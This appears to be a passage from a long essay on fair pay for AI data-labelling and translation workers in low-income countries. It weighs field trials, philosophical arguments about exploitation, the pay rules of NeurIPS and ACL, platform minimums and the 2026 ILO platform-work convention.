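Pay at Sama averaged $301 a month including benefits, which the researchers put at about two and a half times the minimum wage. The trial didn't compare this with other pay levels, such as $200 or $500, so it can't show whether $301 was enough. The referral group earned 37% more than the control group, mostly because it worked 22% more hours a week. Its hourly earnings were about 12% higher (1.37 ÷ 1.22 = 1.12).

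The comparison group also had few good options. About 60% of applicants were unemployed at the start, and almost any steady job would have raised their incomes. Critics of Sama's wages should take that benefit seriously, but it doesn't settle their complaint that the company could have paid workers more out of its client revenue. The trial ended before the OpenAI contract and the work was mostly image tagging, so it didn't measure the effects of reading violent text all day.

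### Home-based work in India

A trial in Mumbai, reported in *What Works for Her?* (Jalota and Ho, 2024), did vary pay. The trial had 3,200 participants and offered data-labelling jobs to married women who were not looking for work. Some could work at home, while others had to go to a women-only office within five minutes' walk, where they could bring their children. According to a World Bank blog post, the jobs took two hours a day, six days a week, and paid up to $60, $150 or $300 a month. At 52 hours a month, that is at most about $1.15, $2.88 or $5.77 an hour.

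Ho reports that 56% of the women started the job when they could do it at home, compared with 27% when it was in the office. Pay that would have doubled the household's income raised the share by only eight percentage points. If that is the difference between the lowest and highest pay rates, the elasticity is roughly 0.12, close to the figure for Mechanical Turk. This assumes take-up of about 38% at the lowest rate and 46% at the highest, which fits the overall average of 42%.

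The low figure has different causes, however. Many of these women had housework and family expectations that $5.77 an hour didn't remove. An employer could fill home-based jobs at $1.15, which is a good argument against treating willingness to work as evidence of fair pay. The women who accepted earned up to five times as much for the same hours at the highest rate.

*Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) describes a trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal that varied the flexibility of jobs rather than pay. Of the women offered data-entry work, 15% took a job in an office, compared with 48% when they could work at home while doing other things. Before the trial, 69% of the women had never worked for pay. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, says the jobs ran on Karya, a Microsoft Research project and the forerunner of the non-profit that now advertises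 $5 an hour.

That inexperience also affects how much an accepted offer reveals. *Learning from Job Offers* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025) surveyed 1,524 of the West Bengal women about their job preferences before and after the trial. It points out that someone without experience of paid work may find it hard to judge which jobs would suit her. A new annotator probably also finds it hard to judge a piece rate, since she does not know how many labels she can finish in an hour.

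### From Mechanical Turk to low-income countries

The studies of data quality and monopsony relied mainly on Mechanical Turk, where most workers lived in the United States. Many could treat a five-cent task as a diversion, so their response to an extra cent is a poor guide to how a Kenyan who lives off data work would respond to a lower monthly income. Horton's results should be a better guide, because 70% of the people hired for low-wage jobs with no minimum wage lived in the Philippines, Bangladesh or India.

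Horton's results may not apply to languages such as Tsonga or Bambara, which have few translators on Upwork. Clients in his study could respond to the minimum wage by choosing a better applicant from a long list. Clients who need these languages would have little room to do that, so they would have to pay more, use machine translation or leave the language out of the dataset. A team that has already promised a benchmark in Bambara will probably pay more, but a company choosing which languages to add to a product may drop Bambara.

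The evidence conflicts most on whether a pay floor reduces hiring. On Mechanical Turk, requesters seem to have had plenty of room to pay more. On the freelance marketplace, the floor shifted some work away from the cheapest workers and eliminated some of it. Both findings could be right for their own markets, because a floor mostly raises pay when workers choose tasks and the requester takes whoever comes, but also changes who gets hired when the client chooses among bidders.

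A team could test within its own project whether higher pay improves quality. The African translation project could have paid a random half of its 48 evaluators 16 cents a question instead of 8, at an extra cost of about $2,340. It could then have hidden some deliberately bad translations among the questions and compared how many each group caught. With 24 people in each group, it could have detected only a large difference, but several projects using the same design could pool their results.

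## Is it fair to pay more than the local average but far less than rich-country rates?

An American team that pays a translator in Nairobi $5 an hour is paying more than most formal jobs there, but about a sixth of what the median American translator earns. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued about whether such a deal can be unfair, mostly using the example of sweatshops (factories in poor countries that break labour standards). Translating reasoning puzzles is safer than sewing in a sweatshop, but the question about pay is the same. The arguments give a requester good reason to pay more than the least the worker would accept, but much weaker reason to think it must pay American rates.

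### What a worker's consent settles

*Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, is one of the most influential defences of jobs that pay little by Western standards. It argues that a worker's acceptance of such a job matters for two reasons. First, it is an exercise of autonomy that others should respect, because people take these jobs for purposes as central to their lives as surviving or educating their children. Second, it is evidence of the worker's preference. Someone who picks one job from a few bad options thinks it is the best of them, so removing it probably makes that person worse off.

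The second reason holds even when the choice is far from free. Zwolinski imagines a kidnapper who asks his captive which of two meals she wants and then serves her the other. She never chose to be there, but ignoring her choice of meal wrongs her further.

Zwolinski uses this to argue that governments, campaigners and consumers should not take the jobs away. He doesn't use it to show that the employer behaves well, or even permissibly. A requester can point to the workers' agreement in reply to people who want to ban the job, but that doesn't answer someone who asks why the pay isn't higher.

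Such jobs are often better than the alternatives. Zwolinski cites a Nike plant in Indonesia where workers earned 5,200 rupiah a day in 1996, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months with 34 platform workers and trainers in Bangladesh and found that people in low-income communities often saw data work as a prestigious technology job. The researchers recruited partly through training centres, where people were probably more optimistic about the work. But the same workers also complained of exploitative pay and unreliable payment, so people can evidently be glad of a job and still think it underpaid.

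Consent counts for less when the worker lacks information, and Zwolinski's answer is to supply the information rather than override the choice. This matters for piece rates, which workers can't easily convert into hourly pay in advance. A team can time a sample of the work and publish the expected hourly pay, so translators know it before they agree.

Zwolinski also accepts that the argument fails if the employer itself has closed off the worker's other options, for example by helping to weaken unions across the country. Non-disclosure agreements in data work could have a similar but milder effect, since they keep workers from finding out which employers pay better.

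### Can a little help be worse than none?

The economist Joan Robinson joked that not being exploited by capitalists is worse than being exploited by them. For example, suppose one American team builds a test only in English and hires nobody in Africa, while another hires African translators at $5 an hour. Critics of low pay will complain only about the second team, even though only that team made any translator better off.

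The non-worseness claim holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone if the deal benefits them, they consent to it, and it harms nobody else. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) notes that Alan Wertheimer, the philosopher who named the claim, rejected it. Zwolinski thinks critics of low wages haven't answered it. They blame Nike for paying its factory workers too little but don't blame it for doing nothing for the much poorer farm workers nearby. To be consistent, they need Wertheimer's interaction principle, which says that dealing with people to their benefit creates special duties towards them. Zwolinski considers whether employers might have such duties because they are well placed to help, and replies that anyone can help by sending a cheque to a charity, which takes minutes.

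Wertheimer's own counterexample to the non-worseness claim is a marriage, which Zwolinski discusses in the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Exploitation, Social Justice*. A has no duty to marry B, but proposes on terms for money, childcare and housework that are unfair to B. Most people would say that A can wrong B by marrying on those terms, although A could have chosen not to marry B without wronging anyone. Defenders of the claim can answer that marriage brings special obligations and employment doesn't.

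Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, therefore looks for an answer within the employment relationship itself, and compares two cases. In the first, A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice. B can't complain that the slice is small, because the cake belongs to A. In the second, A supplies the oven and ingredients, B supplies the skill, and neither could have made the cake without the other. A was free to choose another baker, but once they have baked the cake together, A can't decide alone how much B gets.

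According to Kates, people who describe low-paying firms as "helping" the poor treat wages as a favour to workers. That is clearly wrong for data work, where a team hires a Sepedi translator because it needs Sepedi text that it can't produce itself.

Kates also explains why paying above the national average wage doesn't settle the matter. Whether a deal is fair depends on how much each party gets from it, and a requester could easily beat the average pay of other employees in a translator's country while keeping nearly all the gain from the work.

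Zwolinski's farm workers have no such claim in Kates's account, even if the extra money would do them more good, because they didn't help produce the surplus. They may still have other claims, for example on their own government.

Defenders such as Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell also argue that even if a worker is owed a larger share, the worker can waive it to get the job. Faraci objects by comparing this to a debt. If you owe someone $100 and they accept $50 because they have no way to get the rest, you still owe them $50. Kates adds that a worker who waives the fair wage makes it harder for others to hold out for it. Kates's objection applies more strongly to an annotator of English text, who competes with thousands of others, than to a Bambara translator, who has hardly any competitors.

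Faraci argues that an employer can act wrongly by paying too little even if outsiders should leave the deal alone. The employer can hire on fair terms, while an outsider may only be able to allow the deal or stop it, and stopping it leaves the worker without the job. A university ethics board that could only approve or reject a project would be in that position. A platform can also require clients to pay more. In the minimum-wage experiment on a freelance marketplace, most clients still hired when the platform did this.

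### Splitting the gain from an hour's work

Kates leaves open how large each side's share should be. Invented figures show what the choice involves.

Suppose the translator in Nairobi could earn $2 an hour in the best other job, and the American team would drop the language rather than pay more than $20 an hour. Any wage between $2 and $20 leaves both sides better off, and they have $18 an hour to divide.

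| Hourly pay | Translator's gain | Team's gain | Translator's share of the $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1 | $17 | 6% |
| $5 | $3 | $15 | 17% |
| $8 | $6 | $12 | 33% |
| $11 | $9 | $9 | 50% |

At $5 the translator earns two and a half times as much as in the other job, but the team keeps five sixths of the gain. If fairness means splitting the gain equally, the wage should be $11.

However, an equal split doesn't produce equal pay. Suppose a translator in the United States, whose best other job pays $18, does the same work for the same team. There is only $2 to divide, so an equal split gives a wage of $19. The Nairobi translator would earn $8 less for identical work only because their other options pay less.

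The rule of equal shares can also give the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of someone who sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker dying of thirst in the desert. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain, so the rule implies that the hiker is exploiting the seller.

Another approach is to work out what two rational bargainers would agree on. The mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured by how much it matters to that side. If every dollar matters equally to both, the translator gets $9 of the $18, as before. If extra dollars matter less and less to the translator (say, in proportion to the square root of the gain), the translator gets $6, for a wage of $8. The poorer side does worse because it is more anxious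 to secure the first few dollars, which makes this a poor standard of fairness, though it may describe real bargaining well.

A requester would also struggle to measure the gain. If a team gives its dataset away, much of the benefit goes to whoever uses it. One rough measure is how much the requester saved compared with the next-best source of the same work. By that measure, the African translation project gained almost nothing by hiring people on Upwork, because its agency charged roughly the same per word, though for different texts. But the agency probably hired translators in the same low-wage countries, so its price may already reflect their weak bargaining position.

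### Need, competition and past injustice

Wertheimer judges whether a wage is exploitative by comparing it with what the worker would earn in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability, rather than by requiring a fixed split of the gains. Much of the pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk would probably fail this test, since economists estimated that workers there received less than 20% of the value they produced because requesters had so much power over pay. But Kates objects that the standard is weak where poor workers greatly outnumber jobs, because even perfect competition would then keep wages low. Image labellers in a large city would therefore gain little from it, though translators of a language few others can translate could gain a lot.

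Ruth Sample argues that seeing someone's unmet basic needs mainly as a chance to profit is wrong because it fails to respect that person's worth. Jeremy Snyder, who holds a similar view, concludes that an employer should pay enough to meet those needs. Zwolinski replies that ignoring poor people altogether is no more respectful than employing them at low wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an apple seller to show that it is hard to decide how much of a person's needs a buyer should cover. A customer who buys one apple surely doesn't have to cover the seller's needs for a year. Covering a day's needs sounds more reasonable, but it is unclear whether the customer should pay less if the seller sells many apples.

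The same difficulty arises with a ten-hour translation job, but an hourly living tariff largely solves it. If each client pays an hour's share of a decent living for each hour of work, a translator with enough clients can meet a family's needs without any one client having to cover them all. By that standard, $5 an hour is fair in Nairobi, where the tariff calculated earlier was $2.80. The respect account thus sets a fairly low floor for pay.

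Hillel Steiner argues that a worker is exploited when an earlier injustice, not necessarily the employer's, lets the employer pay less than it otherwise would have to. On this view, a wage of $2 an hour is exploitative if it is that low because somebody unjustly cut off the worker's other options, but not if it is that low because the worker's skills are common, however little $2 buys. Apartheid kept black South Africans out of skilled jobs and decent schools for decades, and that surely still affects the options open to many speakers of Sepedi and Tsonga. Steiner's account would therefore count against a requester who benefits from the resulting low wages, even one that had nothing to do with apartheid.

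John Roemer applies a similar idea to whole groups. Roughly, workers are exploited if leaving the economy with an equal share of its productive assets would make them better off and the owners of capital worse off.

These accounts explain why low local wages can seem an unfair starting point, but they don't help much with setting a rate, because nobody can work out what a Tsonga translator would earn if apartheid had never happened. They do cast doubt on treating the local average as a neutral standard. A team that accepts Steiner's view has a reason to choose the highest defensible benchmark, as the African project did when it used South Africa's average for translators in Mali and Ethiopia.

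### One rate for everyone?

The simplest alternative is to pay everyone the same amount for the same work, wherever they live. The client gets the same product whether a translator lives in Gaborone or Johannesburg. Paying by location also gives workers a reason to hide where they live. Some of the Bangladeshi workers in Rahman and Sultana's ethnography posed as freelancers based in the United States, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their computers' location.

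Some economic accounts of exploitation conflict with the widely shared principle of equal pay for equal work. In the neoclassical version, an employer exploits workers by paying them less than the value their work adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each extra worker usually adds less than the one before, so people hired early and late would deserve different pay for identical tasks. Most people would see that as a reason to reject the theory.

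The principle normally compares people who work for the same employer. It clearly requires a team to pay two Setswana validators in different countries the same, but it less clearly requires a team that hires only in Africa to pay American wages, since that team has no American translators to compare its workers with. But a rule that applies only when a team hires in both places gives the team a reason to hire only in the cheaper one. Supporters of a global rate would say the comparison should be with what the team would have paid at home.

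The most common objection to equal pay is that living costs differ. By the rough price index used earlier, the American median of $28.93 an hour would buy in Nairobi what $117 buys in New York, so equal pay would make the Nairobi translator much better off than the American one. Supporters can reply that a client pays for work, not for a standard of living, and wouldn't normally ask whether a translator in New York has cheap rent. This reply is only partly convincing, because many American employers adjust salaries by city.

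Budgets are a more serious problem. At the American median and the African project's assumed speed, translation would have cost about 7.8 cents a word. The project's translation budget of about $14,000 would have covered only 30% of the text, or two languages in full and part of a third. Defenders of local rates would point out that some translators would have had no work and five or six languages would have had no test.

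The team could also have kept all eight languages and translated only about 1,100 of the 3,674 questions into each. The margin of error on a model's score would have grown from less than two percentage points to about three, which is acceptable for many purposes. The translators as a group would have earned the same total for less than a third of the hours, leaving them time for other clients. So a higher rate on a fixed budget needn't reduce what workers earn, though it does reduce the amount of data.

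Sama's founder warned that high pay disrupts local labour markets. This concern grows with the size of the project, and it doesn't apply to a team that hires a few dozen people for a week. For an employer of thousands, it's more a reason to phase in high wages or, as Karya did in India, limit how much each person can earn than a reason to pay little.

### Can the pay be too high?

Medical researchers have the opposite worry, known as undue inducement or undue influence, that generous pay could lead people to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Slides from the US National Institutes of Health quote official guidance that ethics boards should check the amount and timing of payments. Under that guidance, a payment can be a problem if it is "unusually large" or depends entirely on finishing the study. Annotators are usually workers rather than research subjects, but a team that pays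 ten times the local wage may face the same question from its own ethics board.

The American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks the worry about undue inducement is misplaced. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* sets out his argument. An inducement is undue only if the offer is very attractive, distorts the person's judgement, and leads them to accept serious risks to their basic interests. Emanuel argues that only the risk makes the offer wrong. An attractive offer to do something safe and reasonable harms nobody, even if people accept it for the money. If a study is too dangerous, the remedy is to make it safer or stop it, because cutting the pay leaves participants with the same danger and less money.

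Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* goes further. Ethics boards have to decide whether a study is reasonable without counting the payment as a benefit, and if it passes that test, no amount of money can make it unreasonable.

The argument relies on the board judging the risks correctly, and most commercial data work has no board. The Kenyans who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse for Sama got a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was so disturbing. Emanuel's reasoning suggests keeping the bonus and limiting the exposure, though someone worried about undue inducement might say the bonus tempted poor people into harmful work. A team can't tell in advance who will be worst affected, so workers need to be able to stop without losing what they have already earned.

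Large payments can also tempt people to lie about whether they qualify. This matters for language data, since an annotator who falsely claims to be a native speaker can ruin a dataset. A short language test deals with this problem better than low pay does.

American ethics boards seem to worry about high pay more than their regulator does. *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* describes a concern that paying research participants makes their consent less voluntary, but notes that the evidence for this concern among board members was anecdotal. In 2022 the director of the US office that oversees research on people said that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence, according to Bioethics Today's *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*.

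The people being paid can have a different view of what is fair. In two recent data projects that tried to pay well, the problems with pay included late payments and a fee that one person thought was too low. The contributors were mostly educated professionals, so their experience is a poor guide to how much a large payment might sway someone who urgently needs money.

### Ten times the usual rate in India

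Tattle, a non-profit-minded technology group in India, builds datasets for detecting online abuse and hires people who have experienced that abuse or work with its victims. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed the group from April to December 2024 for *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). In one project, 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sexual violence to test whether language models respond safely. Tattle was to deliver 2,000 prompts to ML Commons, an industry consortium that makes standard tests for AI.

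Tattle reasoned that if it wanted expert knowledge, it should pay for expertise. It offered everyone 1,200 rupees ($13.50) an hour, about ten times the usual rate for data work in India. It paid by the hour rather than per prompt because some contributors were most useful in discussion. Attending all six 90-minute online workshops paid 10,800 rupees, about $120.

The payment scheme ran smoothly, except that Tattle had set the rate low enough to cover more people than took part, which left money over. It shared this out as an extra 932 rupees per workshop, raising the pay by half, to about 1,820 rupees ($20.50) an hour. Even if all 23 people had attended every session, the contributors' pay would have come to about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt. Other teams could promise a minimum rate and a share of any money left over.

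A writer and technology policy consultant who had contributed before turned the project down because the original pay was too low. An assistant professor described the money as "like a gift or a prize" but acknowledged that people with less secure incomes might feel differently. The same hourly rate can be a bonus for one person and less than the going rate for another, and Tattle never found a formula that accounted for people's qualifications, locations and circumstances.

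Funders were a greater obstacle. Tattle's bids often look expensive, and ML Commons accepted this one only as a pilot. Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to win funding for larger datasets on the same terms. The founder of a data-work firm told the researchers that new companies quote very low prices to win contracts, so companies that pay fairly lose out. A requester who wants fair pay therefore has to ask bidders what they pay workers and be willing to reject the lowest bid.

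Tattle also limited the harm, in line with Emanuel's argument. Contributors could open the documents only during the workshops, which took place at most once a week, and Tattle arranged counselling for them.

The evidence comes from a source sympathetic to Tattle. The study's lead author helped Tattle develop its pay principles and took part in the Hindi project, and the 12 interviews included Tattle staff. Contributors may have been reluctant to complain about money to someone on the team. The reports of low funding offers are more credible, since Tattle had no reason to invent a weakness in its own model.

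### The same dollars in 35 countries

For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) had to set pay for contributors around the world. Between December 2024 and October 2025 they ran workshops in which activists, journalists and researchers labelled good and bad practices in news reports about killings of women. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part.

The team paid everyone at the same dollar rates. Contributors got $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, which was $20 an hour if the meeting took an hour. Those who led a discussion group got $100. Twenty-eight people later labelled articles on their own, for a base payment of $40 and between $50 and $150 more if they labelled at least five.

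This scheme avoided rewarding only volume, because the team didn't want to measure contributions by speed, but it produced some odd results. Someone who labelled one article earned $40, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or about $3.20 per article. Someone who stopped at four articles also earned $40, and a fifth would have raised that to at least $90. Contributors couldn't plan around this because the team set the amounts after they had started. The team had considered asking them about the amounts, but feared burdening them with a decision that the budget and payment rules had largely settled. A team that wants contributors to shape the project would do better to tell them the pay before they begin.

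Gao and colleagues explain that they did not pay for the first workshop because it was an introduction and 113 people had registered, far more than they expected to continue. Fifty attended, so paying them the later rate of $60 would have cost $3,000. The team had worried that relying on goodwill favours people who are able to work for free, and an unpaid first step has the same effect.

The universities were also badly prepared to pay people abroad. Researchers had to advance money themselves, and some payments were late, which makes even a generous rate worth less to the worker.

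Gao and colleagues remained uneasy about paying participants the same dollar amount. Sixty dollars is about eight hours' pay at the American federal minimum wage, or 21 hours at the Nairobi living tariff. They hadn't decided how much future payments should reflect this difference. Feedback was mostly positive, and some participants expressed gratitude and even surprise at how the team handled pay compared with other projects, though the team recognised that people may have kept criticism to themselves.

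Both projects recruited people who cared about the subject and mostly had other work. Their experience is useful for teams that need specialist or cultural knowledge, such as whether a sentence would offend a native speaker. It applies less to people who label images all week to pay the rent, because the rate matters more to them than a shared cause.

### Credit, ownership and royalties

In a survey, participants in the workshops on news reporting asked for training, mentoring and public recognition, not only money, and Gao and colleagues named them in the paper's acknowledgements. Commercial workers often can't get such credit. In Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana heard of clients who banned workers from showing finished projects in their portfolios and sometimes threatened legal action against those who claimed credit. This is partly a financial loss for freelancers, because a portfolio helps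 them win work.

Tattle faced a harder question over its other dataset, a list of more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Social media companies could use it to moderate posts. Tattle has considered whether to give it to them or charge for it, and whether to share any income with the contributors as royalties. Kates's argument about the jointly baked cake seems to support royalties, since later income also comes from something the contributors helped make. An hourly wage can't reflect a sale that nobody foresaw. But royalties from a small dataset might barely cover the cost of paying them out, and people who need money now may prefer a higher fee to a share of uncertain sales.

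Communities elsewhere have written licences that aim to let language communities keep some control over their data and get something back from those who use it. Three examples are the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, the Esethu License and the Kaitiakitanga License.

Most of Tattle's contributors didn't ask for such control. Many thought Tattle should decide, and those with an opinion leaned towards giving the data to the platforms, even for free, if it would protect women and queer and trans people from abuse. One called the arrangement unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Only one contributor to the Hindi project, a researcher who had worked with Tattle before, challenged the licence terms and argued for more independent control. Tattle still hasn't decided how to govern its datasets or whether to pay royalties.

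## What do research codes, labour law and the new ILO treaty require?

Researchers who want to publish at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, must accept its rules on pay. An American team that hires a translator in Nigeria must pay at least 26 cents an hour or at least $7.25, depending on which NeurIPS document it follows. National minimum-wage laws do little for freelance translators, and the ILO's June 2026 treaty on platform work requires governments only to consider a minimum for self-employed workers.

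### One NeurIPS rule in three versions

NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* requires authors who hire crowdworkers or contractors to pay at least the minimum wage "in the region where the work is carried out". Authors also fill in a checklist for each paper, and both current versions of it cite the Code but name a different place. The version in the 2026 paper template tells authors to pay at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The wording in the checklist guidelines on the NeurIPS website in April 2026 was "the minimum wage in your country".

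Nigeria's minimum wage of 70,000 naira a month came to about 26 US cents an hour in 2024, based on a 40-hour week. The table shows what each version means for an American team hiring in Nigeria.

| NeurIPS document | Whose minimum wage applies | Lowest hourly pay in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Ethics | The region where the work is done | $0.26 |
| Checklist in the 2026 template | The country of the "data collector" | $7.25 if that means the team, $0.26 if it means the translator |
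| Checklist guidelines, April 2026 | The author's country | $7.25 |

For 1,000 hours of translation, the minimum wage comes to $260 in Nigeria and $7,250 in the United States. The Nigerian annotators on GENDIS earned about $1.08 an hour, four times the Nigerian minimum and 15% of the American one. An American team paying that rate would comply with the Code but fall far short of the April guidelines.

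The Code probably takes precedence, because both versions of the checklist are presented as restatements of it and NeurIPS ties its penalties to the Code. But a team can satisfy every version by paying whichever country's minimum wage is higher. This also protects Americans hired by a Nigerian university, since the words "your country" would allow it to pay 26 cents an hour for work done in Chicago.

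The idea of using the researcher's own minimum wage is older than the checklist. *Responsible research with crowds* (Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2017) recommended it for all academic crowdwork, and one of the paper's six authors was a professional crowdworker.

Where a country has no general minimum wage, as in Ethiopia when the African translation project hired there, the NeurIPS Code requires only "appropriate compensation". NeurIPS also doesn't specify whether the hourly rate should be calculated after counting unpaid time and deducting platform fees. The project's stated minimum of $8.75 an hour is above the American federal minimum, but the estimated $7.01 that a translator kept per hour of work is below it.

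### How NeurIPS enforces it

NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without a checklist, but it doesn't require particular answers. The question about crowdwork asks only whether the paper includes the workers' instructions and details of their pay, so a team that paid 50 cents an hour and disclosed it could truthfully answer "yes". The guidance below the question mentions the minimum wage.

Another question asks whether the research conforms to the Code "in every respect". Authors who answer "no" have to explain why, but a justified "no" on the checklist generally isn't grounds for rejection. Answering "not applicable" to this question means that the authors haven't read the Code.

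Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), reviewers who suspect a violation can flag the paper for an ethics committee. The committee can only comment, but the program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases. Anyone can also report a violation by email, even after publication. As penalties, NeurIPS may revoke a paper's published status and inform the researchers' employers.

Reviewers can judge pay only from what a paper discloses, so a team that publishes low rates runs a greater risk of criticism than one that writes "we paid workers fairly". *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, a 2023 review of the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and of Springer journals, found that the venues' ethics policies weren't put into practice in papers that used crowdworkers. It also found that these papers disclosed less than papers in other fields that rely on crowdworkers. Conferences have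 revised their forms since then, so the finding may be out of date.

### The question that language researchers must answer

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main society for research on language technology, and most papers on translation datasets go to its conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* asks authors whether they reported how they recruited and paid people, and whether they discussed the adequacy of that pay given participants' circumstances, such as their country of residence, but it sets no minimum rate.

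The guidance for this question is more demanding than the question itself. Authors should state the pay for each task, including bonuses, and explain how they estimated task time, how they set the wage and why they consider it fair. The paper by Alhanai and colleagues would meet most of this guidance, but it gives no measured hours and so would miss the time estimate, which matters most to a slow translator.

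ACL Rolling Review may reject a submission without review if the authors systematically omit both the information and a reason for leaving it out. As at NeurIPS, authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. A team could therefore write that it paid local market rates and did not assess whether they were fair.

I think the ACL's approach suits work in low-income countries better than the Code's regional minimum, because a team can't answer the question properly by citing Nigeria's 26 cents. But the approach depends on reviewers knowing what a reasonable wage is in Bamako or Nairobi, and most of them probably don't.

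### Why ethics boards seldom set a floor

Both checklists also include a question about approval by an ethics board. NeurIPS expects authors to follow their institution's procedure, or to arrange an informal review by colleagues if the institution has none.

American ethics boards oversee research on human subjects, roughly meaning people about whom the researcher is collecting information. A translator who produces a Sepedi sentence is usually not a human subject, because the team is studying the sentence. The African project's evaluators are a harder case because they reported whether a sentence struck them as strange or disrespectful, which is partly information about them.

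Even when a board reviews a project, it is unlikely to ask for higher pay, because American boards worry more about payments that are too large. Some language researchers have assumed that crowdwork needs no ethical review if it pays at least the minimum wage, which overlooks risks that fair pay doesn't remove, such as the effects of labelling violent text.

### Platform minimums and the living-wage standard

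Some platforms set their own minimum pay, and they can enforce it more easily than a conference can because they can refuse to publish a job. In 2025 Prolific, which mainly recruits people for academic studies, required at least $8 an hour and recommended $12, wherever the participant lived. It checks the rate against the time participants take, so a requester can't get round the minimum by underestimating the length of a task. The $8 minimum is about five times South Africa's 2024 legal minimum wage. But Prolific accepts participants only from a limited set of mostly rich countries, so its minimum doesn't help most translators of African languages.

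Appen, an Australian data company, adjusts its rate by country. Appen's *Guide to Fair Pay* explains that if a requester opens a job to workers in several countries, the software recommends a price that is fair in the most expensive one. A Brazilian who takes a job also open to Americans therefore benefits from the American rate, but a requester can avoid this by leaving the United States off the list. Appen's *Crowd Code of Ethics* promises only to "strive" for pay above the minimum wage.

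The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, asks for more. Its guidance on sourcing data work recommends paying everyone above the local living wage and running a pilot first to time the task. In Kenya, using the living wage for Lake Naivasha would raise the floor from the labourer's minimum of KSh 161 an hour to KSh 208. The guidance is voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it. NeurIPS lists it as further reading below its Code of Ethics but enforces a lower standard.

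### What national minimum-wage laws leave out

The Code's regional standard depends on national law, which often gives this kind of work little protection. Nigeria's minimum-wage act exempts employers with fewer than 25 workers, part-time workers and anyone on a piece rate. A Nigerian translator paid by the word would therefore have no right to the 70,000-naira minimum wage, even as an employee. A research team can still use the figure as a benchmark, but it can't claim that the law requires it for this job.

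India's Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, recognises gig and platform workers as a separate group. It requires platforms to pay 1% to 2% of their annual turnover into a social security fund, capped at 5% of what they pay those workers. The fund may eventually provide accident cover or a pension, but the code sets no minimum pay for a task, and India's minimum-wage law still protects only employees.

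### Convention No. 193

The International Labour Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, No. 193, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention is a treaty that ILO member states can choose to ratify. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers online tasks such as data labelling as well as taxi rides and deliveries.

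The most detailed legal commentary so far is *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* by Valerio De Stefano (2026), a labour law professor in Toronto. De Stefano discloses having assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and some of the readings are generous to workers. The commentary quotes the main articles in full, so readers can compare the interpretation with the text. The table sets out the provisions that matter most for pay.

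| Subject | Platform workers who are employees | Self-employed platform workers |
|---|---|---|
| Money owed (Article 10) | On time and in full, minus lawful deductions | The same |
| Minimum wage (Article 10) | At least the legal or negotiated minimum, excluding tips | Governments must consider whether to provide it |
| Work expenses (Article 10) | Compensation, according to national law | No guarantee |
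| Information on pay and deductions (Article 11) | Accurate, timely and easy to understand | The same |
| Social security (Article 12) | As good as for other employees | As good as for other self-employed people |
| Automated decisions to withhold pay or suspend an account (Article 15) | A review on request, with human involvement | The same, though governments may adapt it |

The treaty's minimum-wage rule is weaker for self-employed workers, and most crowdworkers are self-employed. Iftikhar Ahmad argued in WageIndicator's *Platform workers and pay* that the draft had a "much weaker, discretionary rule" for workers who weren't employees. The draft rule applied to them "to the extent possible and as appropriate". The final duty to "give consideration" seems weaker still, because a government could consider a minimum wage for self-employed workers and decide against it.

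Ruwan Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), makes the best case for the clause. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe writes that this is the first ILO convention to provide for extending minimum-wage protection to self-employed people, and that governments will have to report to the ILO's experts on what they have done about it. Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia have already found ways to extend such protection to some platform workers who aren't employees. These are all rich places with labour inspectors and, in most cases, platforms that have to operate locally. Mali's government would have much less power over a website based in California.

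### One Upwork job under the convention

Suppose South Africa ratified the convention and wrote it into national law. A self-employed translator there accepted a fifth of the African project's text on Upwork for $350, as in the earlier examples.

Upwork would probably count as a platform under the convention. De Stefano explains that the definition excludes a simple noticeboard but covers a site that structures payment, matching, ratings or ranking. Upwork holds the client's money and publishes a job success score.

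The translator would probably still be self-employed. Article 9 requires governments to ensure that workers are classified mainly by the facts of their work and pay, whatever the contract calls them. De Stefano's signs of disguised employment include being unable to negotiate prices, build up clients or choose working methods. A translator on Upwork can usually do these things, even though this project's price was fixed. Someone who labels images on a microtask platform has a stronger claim to be an employee.

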